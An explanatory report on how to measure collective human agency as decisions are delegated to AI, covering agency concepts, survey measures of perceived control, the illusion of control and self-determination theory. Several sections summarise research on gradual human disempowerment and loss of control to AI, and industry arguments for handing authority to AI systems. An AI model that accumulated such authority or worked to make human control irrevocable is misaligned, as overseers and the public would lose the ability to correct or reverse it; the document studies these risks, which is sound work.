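# Measuring Collective Human Agency as Decisions Shift to AI

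## What collective human agency is and what a measure of it must do

Collective human agency is the ability of a group of people to bring about, block or reverse outcomes together. A town has some of it when its residents can get a bus route restored, and a country has some when its voters can remove a government. Psychologists and development economists have spent decades measuring how much say individuals have over their own lives and how much they think they have, but there is no accepted measure of agency for whole populations. This gap has started to matter because people, companies and governments are handing more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Even if each handover is sensible on its own, humans could still be losing collective agency overall.

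### Agency and its neighbours

Much of the work on measuring agency starts from the economist Amartya Sen's account of it. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) examines that account to work out what a survey would have to ask. For Sen, agency is what people can do "in line with" their own conception of the good. It is therefore the ability to set goals one values and to act on them in ways that can make a difference. Someone has little agency if they choose freely among options that change nothing, or if they efficiently carry out another person's purposes.

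Sen also distinguishes direct control from effective power. People have direct control when they make the choice and carry out the procedure themselves. They have effective power when they get a result because they would have chosen it, even if others do the work. A resident who never attends council meetings has effective power over the street lights if the council installs them because residents want them. If the council installs them to please a shopkeeper, a resident who wanted the lights is lucky but has no effective power over them. Some effective power belongs only to groups, as in this example, where no single resident could have got the lights installed.

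Agency is easy to confuse with related ideas such as autonomy and perceived control. Suppose Marek handles all the money for himself and Ana, who finds bills tedious and is happy to leave them to him. She makes none of the decisions, but she has autonomy in the psychological sense, because she acts for reasons she endorses and nobody is pressuring her. She also has high perceived control, the influence a person believes she has, because she is sure she could take the accounts back. But if the accounts are in Marek's name alone and the bank will not talk to her, she has almost no agency over money, even though her autonomy and perceived control are unchanged.

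Ana might instead have what Alkire would call ability without autonomy. She might hold every password and understand the accounts perfectly, but do the books each month only because Marek shouts if she does not. If the bank then adds Ana's name and she starts running the accounts as she sees fit, a development economist would call this empowerment, meaning a gain in agency together with the conditions that make it effective.

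No household in their building can replace the basement boiler alone, but the residents' association can, and that is collective agency. It is not the sum of what the residents can do separately. Twelve capable households that cannot agree on a meeting date will still have no hot water. Alkire cites the psychologist Albert Bandura for the general point that talented people often do badly as a group because they cannot work together.

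### How reasonable handovers could add up

Delegation means letting another person or an AI system make a decision or prepare it. By the end of 2026 it had reached household errands. On 2 December OpenAI opened its Dots, assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and act without a prompt, to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an assistant that notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that US subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a built-in wallet, and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Delegation has gone much further inside some firms. Anthropic's model Claude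 was writing over 90% of the company's codebase by September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

The television's owner still clicks "approve". If we counted who gave final approval, the human share of such decisions would be 100%, even though the assistant chose what to look for and when to raise it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control by handing one decision after another to AI, even if no single handover looks like a loss of control, no AI system seeks power and there is no sudden jump in capability. The argument starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state currently serve human wants fairly well, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human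 labour and thought to run, which limits how far they can drift from what people will put up with. The paper argues that the second reason matters more, and that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI weakens both. When they wrote, labour's share of US economic output had stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70% of output. People earn wages, and firms decide what to produce based on how people spend them. If AI does the work, people earn less in wages and their spending has less influence on production. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials might refuse an order. A government that lives off taxes on AI profits needs fewer of all three. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but that limit disappears once machines can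 also create and spread ideas.

Competition drives the process, because a firm or country that insists on human review of every decision falls behind one that does not. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, citizens come to depend on the state as it stops depending on them. The end point is a population "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This slow loss, through many separate handovers that are each reasonable on their own, is called gradual disempowerment.

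The evidence behind the chain is uneven. The argument about the state has a real precedent in rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and answer less to their citizens. For culture, the paper offers theory and one small case. "Sydney", a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, became famous and so entered the training data of later models. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes the mechanisms proposed in gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. One part of the argument matters for measurement even to a reader who doubts the rest. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment in which people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Output and incomes would look strong throughout, so neither could serve as a warning.

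What would one look at instead? Most writing about loss of control concerns AI systems that their operators can no longer restrain. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the humans. They define control as being able to set attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. (Humanity does not control the sunrise, however much it likes the result. Sen's "because" does the same job.) On their analysis, control has four requirements:

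- People can set goals and change them later.
- They have a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of the group pull towards compatible ends.

A failure in any one of them is enough for humans to lose control, even if no AI system gains it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control, though nobody in particular has gained it. Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who has lost control, and at what level. A commuter who follows the navigation app at every turn no longer chooses the route but still chooses the destination.

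### When delegation is a loss

Two clients follow every recommendation their financial adviser makes. One could dismiss the adviser tomorrow. The other no longer understands her own holdings, cannot tell good advice from bad, and knows of nobody else who would take her on. A count of decisions would not distinguish the two clients, but they differ in revocability, which is whether those who delegated a decision could take it back in practice. Revocability depends on more than legal rights, since the second client may be legally free to leave.

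*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, also distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. Development economists drew a similar distinction earlier. Alkire notes that when a respondent reports that somebody else makes a household decision, some researchers recommend asking whether the respondent could make it if they wished to.

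The follow-up question does not measure whether a group can take back the decisions its members have each handed to AI. Every firm in an industry may be able to switch off its AI system, and every manager may truthfully say so in a survey. But if the first firm to switch off its system would lose its customers to the others, none will, and the industry cannot go back unless the firms act together or a government forces them to.

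All this assumes that losing human control would be bad, which some people in the industry dispute. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reports that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their favourite example is the self-driving car. Once statistics show that it crashes less often than people do, they argue, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths, and the same reasoning applies to curing disease and preventing disasters. This argument is serious, because handing over a decision is not always oppressive, as when a patient lets a surgeon choose the incision. Control is also not always good. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery,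 is not. A crude index of human control would miss this distinction and count a tyrant's loss of power as a loss of human control.

Other people in the industry object strongly. Mills quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejecting any "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, argues that even optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks much of the industry expects AI to take over steering society because it seems inevitable, not because anyone finds it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

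Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, while Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes his reply, in which he distinguished AI governing a society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but it does not settle the matter, because gradual disempowerment is the claim that enough tasks, added together, amount to governing. Someone would have to measure how close the tasks handed to AI have come to that point.

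A good measure should not decide this dispute in advance. An index based on the human share of decisions counts every driverless car as a loss, while one based on welfare alone shows no loss as long as people are comfortable. Revocability is a better basis, because people who welcome driverless cars and people who dread them can both want to know whether humans could go back to driving. But it is not completely neutral either. Teslo recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who regarded permanent rule by a benevolent AI as much better than extinction. He might accept irrevocability in exchange for survival. A measure can report a loss of revocability, but people will still disagree about whether to accept it.

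### The housing panel

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare measures. Five people sit on a city's housing panel. Every month they review about thirty applications and decide by majority who gets the vacant flats, so three votes decide each application. Caseworkers visit the applicants and write the files, and the members read them before voting. Then the city buys an AI system that summarises each file and recommends yes or no. The members keep their votes and can ignore the recommendation.

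In the first year, the members read the summary, then the file, and overrule the system a few times a meeting. They finish by lunch and are pleased with this. By the third year, three of the five vote with the system and no longer open the files. Any three members form a decisive coalition, a group that can settle an outcome whatever the others want. The system's recommendation therefore settles every case, and the two members who still read everything affect no outcomes. By the fifth year, the city has let the caseworkers go and the system also compiles the files. Returning to the old process would take a year of hiring. Throughout this time, the minutes have shown five humans voting and reaching a result.

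In its first year, the panel delegated a good deal without losing any collective agency, but by the fifth year it had lost most of it. The third year is harder to judge, because the three members could start reading again next month if something gave them a reason to.

### Five tests for a measure

Any measure has to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when nothing has changed. Alkire gives an example of a measure that is reliable but not valid. Surveys often use possessions such as land or tools as a stand-in for agency. Two people may have the same land and tools, but one loves farming, while the other longs to play the guitar in the city and stays for the sake of ageing parents. A land register is reliable because it gives the same figures every time, but it is not a valid measure of agency because it ranks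 these two people as equals. Counting the human votes on the housing panel is also reliable but not valid.

For collective agency in a time of growing delegation, five more specific tests apply.

1. Does it fall when people lose control? Between the panel's first year and its fifth, the score has to drop. Attendance and votes cast do not.
2. Does it stay level when delegation is welcome and revocable? A measure that sounds the alarm in the first year, when the members are reading the files and overruling the system, will soon have nobody listening to it.
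3. Does it capture groups as well as individuals? In the third year two members can honestly report that they make up their own minds on every application. An average of five such answers would miss that their votes no longer matter.
4. Is it comparable over time? After five years with the system, a member may use "I decided" for what she would once have called "I agreed".
5. Does it resist gaming? If the city publishes the overrule rate as proof of human oversight, members can overrule three trivial recommendations a month and change nothing. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people are rewarded for improving it.

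The first two tests conflict. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether humans can still follow it. The first two figures would probably rise as people lost control, but they would rise just as fast if people were delegating happily and could stop whenever they liked. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list how to distinguish useful augmentation from the displacement of human influence as an open research question.

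## Asking people how much control they have, alone and together

One way to tell whether people have lost control or delegated it happily is to ask them. Psychologists and political scientists have asked people about control since the 1950s, and in the past two years several pollsters have included AI in their questions about it. All of these surveys measure perceived control, so their usefulness depends on how accurately people judge their own influence.

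### One person's control

The simplest measure is a single question from the World Values Survey, which researchers have run in dozens of countries since 1981. Respondents rate how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. When answering, they decide which parts of life matter and whom to compare themselves with.

In 1966, the psychologist Julian Rotter introduced a scale designed to measure whether people think what happens to them depends on what they do (an internal locus of control) or on luck, fate and powerful people (an external one). Respondents choose between paired statements, and each external choice adds a point. Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler's 1978 mastery scale is shorter and more personal, with seven statements about whether respondents can do anything about the important things in their own lives.

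Two other scales that often come up in discussions of agency measure things less closely related to it. The General Self-Efficacy Scale, by Ralf Schwarzer and Matthias Jerusalem, measures how confident people are that they can cope with whatever happens, which they can be without having any say in what happens. The Sense of Agency Scale, which Adam Tapal and colleagues published in 2017, measures the feeling of controlling one's own movements and thoughts, so a prisoner could get a perfect score despite having little control over daily life.

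| Measure | Sample item | Scoring | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey question | Freedom of choice and control over one's life | 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal) | Internal consistency does not apply to a single question |
| Rotter's locus of control | "What happens to me is my own doing", against a statement about lacking control | 23 scored pairs; 0 to 23, higher is more external | Internal consistency 0.65 to 0.79; retest 0.49 to 0.83 |
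| Pearlin's mastery scale | "I have little control over the things that happen to me" | 7 statements; 7 to 28 | Internal consistency usually 0.7 to 0.8 |
| General Self-Efficacy Scale | "I can usually handle whatever comes my way" | 10 statements; 10 to 40 | Internal consistency 0.76 to 0.90 |
| Sense of Agency Scale | "My actions just happen without my intention" | 13 statements; separate positive and negative scores | Internal consistency around 0.8 |

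Internal consistency is high when people who agree with one statement in a scale tend to agree with the others. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k statements whose answers have an average correlation of r. Seven statements with an average correlation of 0.3 give 2.1 / 2.8, or 0.75, which most researchers would accept. A scale with enough statements can therefore reach an acceptable alpha even if the answers are only modestly correlated. Nor does an acceptable alpha show that the statements are about control, since seven statements about cheerfulness could score just as well.

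One person's answer to a single question is a noisy measure of how much control they think they have, but the noise averages out across a population. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of about 2.3, the mean of 1,000 answers has a standard error of 2.3 / √1000, or about 0.07 points. Averaging cannot remove errors that everybody makes in the same direction, and most of the problems with measuring perceived control are of this kind.

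The scores respond to events. Pearlin and colleagues interviewed about 1,100 adults in the Chicago area in 1972 and again in 1976, and found that losing a job and running short of money lowered people's mastery. Scores can also shift slowly over decades. When Jean Twenge and colleagues pooled four decades of studies using Rotter's scale, the average American college student in 2002 gave more external answers than about 80% of students had in the early 1960s. But this decline in perceived control may have had little to do with how much control students actually had, since many colleges still set curfews for women in the early 1960s.

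### What people can do together

In one of Rotter's pairs, the respondent chooses between the view that an average citizen can influence government decisions and the view that a few powerful people run the world. Herbert Mirels found in 1970 that items like this one formed a separate cluster from those about the respondent's own life. In 1969, Patricia Gurin and colleagues had found that students at historically Black colleges who blamed the social system for racial inequality were more willing to join collective action than those who blamed individual failings. Separating the two kinds of item matters because a belief in outside forces, which looks like passivity on Rotter's scoring, gave these students a reason to organise.

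Political scientists by then had their own measure, political efficacy, which they later split in two. Internal political efficacy is confidence in one's ability to understand politics and take part in it. A typical item is "I consider myself well-qualified to participate in politics". External political efficacy is the belief that government responds to people, and researchers usually measure it through disagreement with statements such as "People like me don't have any say about what the government does". AI could easily make the two diverge. For example, a resident may well feel better qualified to take part when a chatbot explains planning law and drafts her objection, while the planning office now uses another AI system to sort the objections and no longer reads them.

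External efficacy is closer to collective agency, but its history should make anyone cautious. In the American National Election Studies, about a quarter of respondents in 1960 agreed that public officials don't care much what people like them think. By 1994 about two thirds did. Yet the Voting Rights Act of 1965 falls between those dates, and it gave millions of Black southerners a vote they could actually use. By that standard Americans had gained collective agency during a period in which they felt they were losing it. (Other things also changed, including the cost of campaigns, so the respondents may have been partly right.)

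Answers about government also depend on who is governing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of US adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The two parties moved in opposite directions over that period, during which the presidency changed parties. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose 20 points to 74% among Democrats. The question is about the government's competence, not citizens' influence over it, but answers about influence could also depend on who is governing. *How the World Lives with AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but this doesn't show whether they think they can influence either.

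Albert Bandura defined collective efficacy as a group's shared belief in what its members can achieve together. He described two ways to measure it, both of which average the members' answers. A researcher can ask each member how well they can do their own part, or how well the group can perform as a whole. Asking about each member's part suits a gymnastics team, where the scores add up, but Bandura thought it better to ask about the whole for a football team, where results depend on how the players work together. He advised against having the group discuss the question and agree on one answer, because the more powerful members would sway the result.

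The two methods can give different results for the city's housing panel. In the third year, all five members could honestly report that they know how to judge an application. But if they were asked whether the panel would catch a bad recommendation, the two who still read the files might hesitate, because they have noticed that their colleagues no longer read them.

The best evidence that such answers measure something real comes from Chicago. Robert Sampson, Stephen Raudenbush and Felton Earls surveyed 8,782 residents of 343 neighbourhoods there in 1995 and published the results in *Neighborhoods and Violent Crime* (1997). They asked how likely neighbours were to step in if, for example, children were skipping school and hanging around on a corner, or the city threatened to close the nearest fire station. They also asked whether neighbours trusted and helped one another. The two sets of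 answers were so closely correlated across neighbourhoods (0.80) that the researchers combined them into one score.

They then compared the scores with violence, measured by residents' reports, experiences of victimisation and official homicide counts. Violence was lower where collective efficacy was higher, even after they allowed for poverty, the makeup of the population and residential turnover. A neighbourhood two standard deviations higher in collective efficacy had an expected homicide rate about 40% lower. The link was weaker but remained when they also allowed for earlier homicides. Violence could still partly explain low collective efficacy, since people who live with it have good reason to expect less of their neighbours.

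Two features of this design are worth copying. The residents judged specific situations, which leaves less room for mood to affect their answers than a question about life in general. The researchers also calculated reliability for neighbourhoods instead of individuals. It was 0.80 with 20 respondents per neighbourhood and 0.91 with 50, so a few dozen residents are enough to describe a neighbourhood even if any one person's answers are unreliable.

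### What people expect from AI

The largest international survey of perceived control and AI is in *A matter of choice* (2025), the Human Development Report of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Between November 2024 and January 2025, UNDP surveyed about a thousand people in each of 21 countries. Respondents answered by telephone, except in Germany and the United States, where they answered online, according to a presentation of the report. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* reports that the interviews took place in 36 languages and that the 21 countries together represent 63% of the world's population.

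UNDP borrowed the World Values Survey question almost word for word, asking how much "freedom of choice and control" people feel they have "over the way your life turns out". It then asked how much they expected to have in five years, "as digital technologies, including artificial intelligence, become more integrated into daily life". UNDP counted answers of 8 to 10 on the ten-point scale as high control. It grouped the results by the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines income, education and life expectancy.

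| Country group | High control now | High control expected in five years | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium HDI | 44.6% | 45.8% | +1.2 |
| High HDI | 56.5% | 57.5% | +1.0 |
| Very high HDI | 45.4% | 32.1% | −13.3 |

With samples of this size, a drop of 13 points is too large to be chance. People in the richest countries expect to have less control, while people elsewhere expect hardly any change. The reason for the expected loss is less certain, because UNDP did not ask how much control people would expect to have in five years without AI. A 75-year-old may well expect less control over her life for reasons unrelated to AI. Older respondents did expect larger losses than younger ones, and rich countries have older populations.

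UNDP's *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offers an explanation for the contrast, with the caution that it needs more research. People in rich countries may have seen more automation and heard more about surveillance and job losses, while in poorer countries AI may look like a way to get health care, schooling or a loan that is otherwise hard to get. Exposure to AI alone cannot fully explain the contrast. In the United States, 33% of adults under 30 told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they interact with AI at least several times a day, against 19% of those over 64. Yet young people are not the more pessimistic group in UNDP's data, as they should be if contact with AI made people fear for their control.

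The cut-off at 8 is also a problem, because the figure falls when a respondent goes from 8 to 7, and so leaves the high-control group, but not when one goes from 7 to 1. The starting levels are puzzling, given that people in the world's richest countries report almost the same amount of control over their lives as people in its poorest, even though they probably have more.

### Control over AI itself

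UNDP's questions are about life as a whole, while Pew Research Center (2025) asked American adults about AI in particular, in August 2024 and again in June 2025. Asked how much control they have in whether AI is used in their lives, 59% answered "not too much" or "none" in 2024 and 57% did in 2025, a difference within sampling error. Asked whether they were comfortable with their control over how AI is used in their lives or would like more, 55% wanted more in 2024 and 61% did in 2025.

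So within a year, demand for control grew while perceived control stayed the same. Perhaps people had found more uses of AI they wanted a say in. People could want more control without wanting less AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the same June survey, 73% would let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks. Between the two surveys, the share who thought they would never trust AI with important decisions fell from 63% to 54%. Most of those who moved became unsure rather than switching to yes.

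By June 2026 Pew had also asked about healthcare. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 53% of adults think they have little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% would like more. The 53% is lower than the earlier 57% for the general question, but the healthcare question included a "not sure" option, which 14% chose (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the general question did not. Among those who gave a definite answer about healthcare, about 62% reported little or no say. Whether patients appear to have more or less say than people in general therefore depends on how the "not sure" answers are treated.

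In the same survey, 46% of respondents were not sure whether any provider had ever used AI in their care. Of the 16% who knew that one had, only 22% understood very or extremely well how it was used. This is a more basic limit on asking people how much control they have, because a patient cannot notice losing her say over a decision to AI if she doesn't know AI was involved. If hospitals adopted AI without telling patients, perceived control could stay level. It might well fall once they told patients, even though the patients would be better able to object.

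White adults were also much more likely to report little or no say (60%) than Black (43%), Asian (42%) or Hispanic adults (40%). White patients in the United States are unlikely to have the least influence over their doctors, so ranking the groups by this question would probably give the wrong order. White adults may expect more say, or be more willing to complain about not having it.

In a 2025 survey, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center defined human agency as "the ability to act independently in the world" and found that Americans expected AI to do it more harm than good. This definition biases the question towards harm, because any delegation makes a person less independent, even if she can take the decision back at any time.

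*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes the centre's May 2026 poll of 1,505 adults, 1,163 of whom used chatbots or similar language models. Under the heading of human agency, it reports that 55% were not confident that people will keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident. Users were far more positive about AI's effect on their own thinking than these predictions about other people would suggest. Of the users, 42% thought AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% thought it had made it worse. For decision-making, the figures were 39% and 6%.

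Both beliefs could be correct, if the damage is still to come or falls mainly on people who answered differently. But people generally rate themselves above average and tend to think that media influence others more than themselves. Some of the users' answers were also less positive. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% felt they were growing too dependent on AI for answers and 22% had felt manipulated, which a poll that asked only about self-improvement would have missed.

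### More capable, no more influential

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the same contrast in much closer detail in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Most of the team worked for Jigsaw, a unit of Google, or for the research firm Gemic. The team studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used a chatbot every day. In the spring of 2025, participants recorded short videos about their experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. Some were also interviewed with a friend or relative, who could contradict them.

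What participants described most often was a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five kinds:

- instrumental, or getting tasks done;
- cognitive, or thinking clearly and forming opinions;
- affective, or understanding and managing emotions;
- relational, or dealing with other people;
- structural, or finding one's way through institutions and shaping them.

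Structural gains were less common than the others, and most of the examples involve people learning to navigate existing systems. Koh, a father in Singapore, learned enough about autism from a chatbot to judge whether his son's clinicians knew their job, and no longer felt out of control. This helped him but did not change the clinics. Participants generally did not feel that using AI gave them any more influence over the labour market, government or AI itself. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, described feeling powerless and said, "I can't stop it."

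The feeling of capability also persisted surprisingly well when AI failed. A chatbot promised Rhonda, an American business owner, an investor presentation and failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. She also credited the chatbot with helping her leave a religious cult, so her belief shouldn't be dismissed as delusion. But because such a belief can persist after a serious failure, asking people how capable they feel is a poor way to detect failures.

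The gains were largest among people whose lives were unpredictable and who had little money or support to fall back on. They tended to use AI for more things and to feel more transformed by it. Angela, who was juggling several jobs after losing a parent, called her chatbot an advisor and a "big sister". It had taken over a role her best friend used to play. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used AI for paperwork and noticed no great change in himself. If this pattern is general, a survey could show perceived control rising fastest among the people who would find it hardest to give up AI.

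The finding comes from only 51 participants, so nobody can say how general it is. Daily users are also a selected group, because most people who felt stupid or helpless when using chatbots have stopped using them. This probably inflates the personal gains. It explains less of the gap between personal and social influence, because the same people reported both. Beacock and colleagues note that some of the gains may be illusory, and that their participants mainly used chatbots, before systems that act on their own became widespread.

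### How perceived control can rise while actual control falls

Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake for half a century. In 1975 Ellen Langer published an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted nearly $9 on average, compared with about $2 for the others. Langer called this the illusion of control, because choosing a ticket had no effect on the odds.

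Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson measured it more exactly in 1979. Students could press a button or leave it alone, and then a green light did or did not come on. Their actual control was the difference between two probabilities:

control = P(light if they press) − P(light if they don't)

If the light comes on 75% of the time either way, control is zero. Students who were not depressed nevertheless thought they had a fair amount of it. When the light came on only 25% of the time either way, they correctly saw that they had little or none. They were judging their control partly by how often things turned out well. (Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the study's more famous result, that depressed students judge more accurately.)

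An AI system that works well makes good outcomes more common. That alone could raise perceived control, whatever happens to the probabilities in the formula.

The housing panel in its third year is a harder case. Suppose one of the two members who still read the files agrees with the system on 27 of the month's 30 applications. Her vote then matches the result nine times out of ten, and even someone who applied the formula carefully to the minutes would conclude that she had a lot of control. Yet three colleagues vote with the system every time, so every result would have been the same if she had voted the other way. She could find this out only by asking what would have happened, which neither her experience nor the minutes can show.

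People who feel more capable with AI may be right. If an assistant gets Ana her refund because she wanted one, she has what Sen calls effective power, and her sense of control is accurate. If the assistant would have done the same whatever she wanted, her sense of control is an illusion. The two situations feel the same to her until the assistant does something she doesn't want.

People can also underestimate their control. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore showed in 2011 that people do this when they have a lot of control, and overestimate it when they have little. This may matter more for measurement than the illusion of control itself, because it narrows the range of answers. Suppose people with 90% control over an outcome report 70%, and people with 10% control report 40%. A fall of 80 points would then appear in the survey as a fall of 30. (These figures are invented, but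 the errors are in the direction Gino and colleagues found.) If that fall were spread over ten years, it would be easy to attribute to mood, elections or the news.

### The measures against the five tests

Whether scores fall when people lose control depends a great deal on how specific the question is. The World Values Survey item covers every part of life, including health, money and family, so a large loss in one area barely changes the score. A member of the housing panel could lose all influence over who gets a flat and still reasonably give her life an 8. Pew's questions are narrower, but they are about whether and how AI is used, and someone might have no say over that and still be able to get a bad decision reversed. Questions like the one about the Chicago fire station look more promising. A pollster could ask how likely it is that residents would get the housing system withdrawn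 if they thought its decisions were unfair. Respondents might be wrong about that too, but the question would at least be about their collective control over the system.

Measures of perceived control are best at staying level when delegation is welcome and revocable. Ana's mastery score is unlikely to change much when she leaves the bills to Marek. But the same is true if the bank would refuse to deal with her, as long as she hasn't tried to call, so the score would miss that she can't take the bills back. Whether she acts for reasons she endorses is a separate matter, which psychologists measure with the Relative Autonomy Index.

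Personal scales alone can't measure how much control a group has, because twelve households that each feel in control of their own lives can still fail to replace a shared boiler. External political efficacy measures whether people think government listens to "people like me", which is little guide to what those people could do together. Of these measures, only collective efficacy was designed to assess a group's ability to act together, and researchers know it best in neighbourhoods, where residents can see what their neighbours do. Nobody sees a whole industry or country that way, so a manager asked whether her industry could go back to working without AI would mostly be guessing.

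Answers are hard to compare over time because people may get used to having less say. A patient who has never known a doctor work without AI may report "some" control where her mother would have reported "none". Researchers can partly correct for differences in how people in different countries use the scale with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people whom every respondent rates. For comparisons over time, keeping the wording and answer options fixed would already be an improvement.

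Gaming has not been much of a problem so far, because hardly anyone has had a reason to raise a nation's mastery score. That would change if AI companies or governments published the share of users who feel in control. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues showed in 2018 how easily a company could improve such a figure. People in their study were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings did anything.

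## Asking whose reasons people act on

Two people can hand the same decision to an AI system and keep equally little say in it, even if one wants to hand it over and the other does so because his employer insists. This difference in motivation is central to self-determination theory, which psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s. According to the theory, everyone needs autonomy, competence (feeling able to do things) and relatedness (feeling close to other people).

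Autonomy here means acting willingly, and people can willingly depend on others. *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) calls this "autonomous dependence". It cites studies of teenagers in Belgium, China and Greece in which researchers could distinguish whether the teenager or the parents made a decision from whether the teenager felt pressured. In such research, willingness has predicted well-being better than independence has.

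The theory sorts motives by how far people endorse them:

- External: people act to get a reward or avoid a punishment, or because circumstances force them. A nurse follows an AI rota because her manager disciplines anyone who doesn't.
- Introjected: people act to avoid guilt or blame, or to win approval. A programmer uses a coding assistant because he would feel slow beside colleagues who do.
- Identified: people act because they value the result.
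- Integrated: the action fits their values as a whole and their idea of who they are.
- Intrinsic: people enjoy the activity itself.

Researchers often merge identified, integrated and intrinsic motives into a single "autonomous" category.

### A questionnaire about needs

The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale has 24 statements, with four on the satisfaction of each need and four on its frustration. Frustration has its own statements because the theory treats it as more than a lack of satisfaction. A dull job may give someone little autonomy, while a bullying boss actively blocks it. *Context Matters* quotes a version for music students, in which one statement on autonomy frustration is that most of the things the student does feel like "I have to".

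Chen and colleagues tested the scale on 1,051 people (average age 20) in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. They found evidence that the statements meant the same thing in all four countries. Satisfaction of each need predicted well-being, and frustration of each predicted ill-being, about equally strongly across countries. These links were no weaker among people with little desire for more autonomy, competence or relatedness. This counts against the common objection that autonomy is a Western preference, though the participants were young and the links are correlational.

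*Basic psychological needs satisfaction* (Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues, 2025) later tested the six-part structure on a much larger sample of 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. The structure held up, with "partial-to-strong" measurement invariance, which is the degree to which the same score means the same thing in different groups. "Partial" means that some statements worked differently from place to place, so small differences between countries' averages may not be real.

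The autonomy statements can be less reliable than those for the other needs. *From the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction to Intrinsic Motivation*, which used a Spanish-language version, reported reliability of 0.61 for autonomy satisfaction, compared with 0.77 for competence and 0.75 for relatedness. Satisfaction and frustration may also be less distinct than the theory suggests. Among German-speaking students in *How Can Students Feel More Vital Amidst Severe Restrictions?*, the two were strongly negatively correlated for each need, with correlations between −0.76 and −0.92.

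The bigger problem for tracking delegation is that the original statements, like the World Values Survey question, are about life in general. Researchers can narrow them, as Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund (2021) did for jobs in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale*. They found that the structure held in three Norwegian samples and one English one, again with partial invariance.

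### From motives to a single number

The Relative Autonomy Index (RAI) is specific from the start. A researcher picks one area of life, such as savings or working hours, and asks how far each kind of motive explains what the respondent does there. Answers run from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true). If there are several statements about one kind of motive, the researcher averages them. The three averages then go into a formula:

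RAI = 3 × autonomous − 1 × introjected − 2 × external

The weights follow the theory's ordering, so outside pressure lowers the score more than guilt does. Scores range from 3 − 4 − 8 = −9 to 12 − 1 − 2 = +9, and a positive score means that willingness outweighs pressure.

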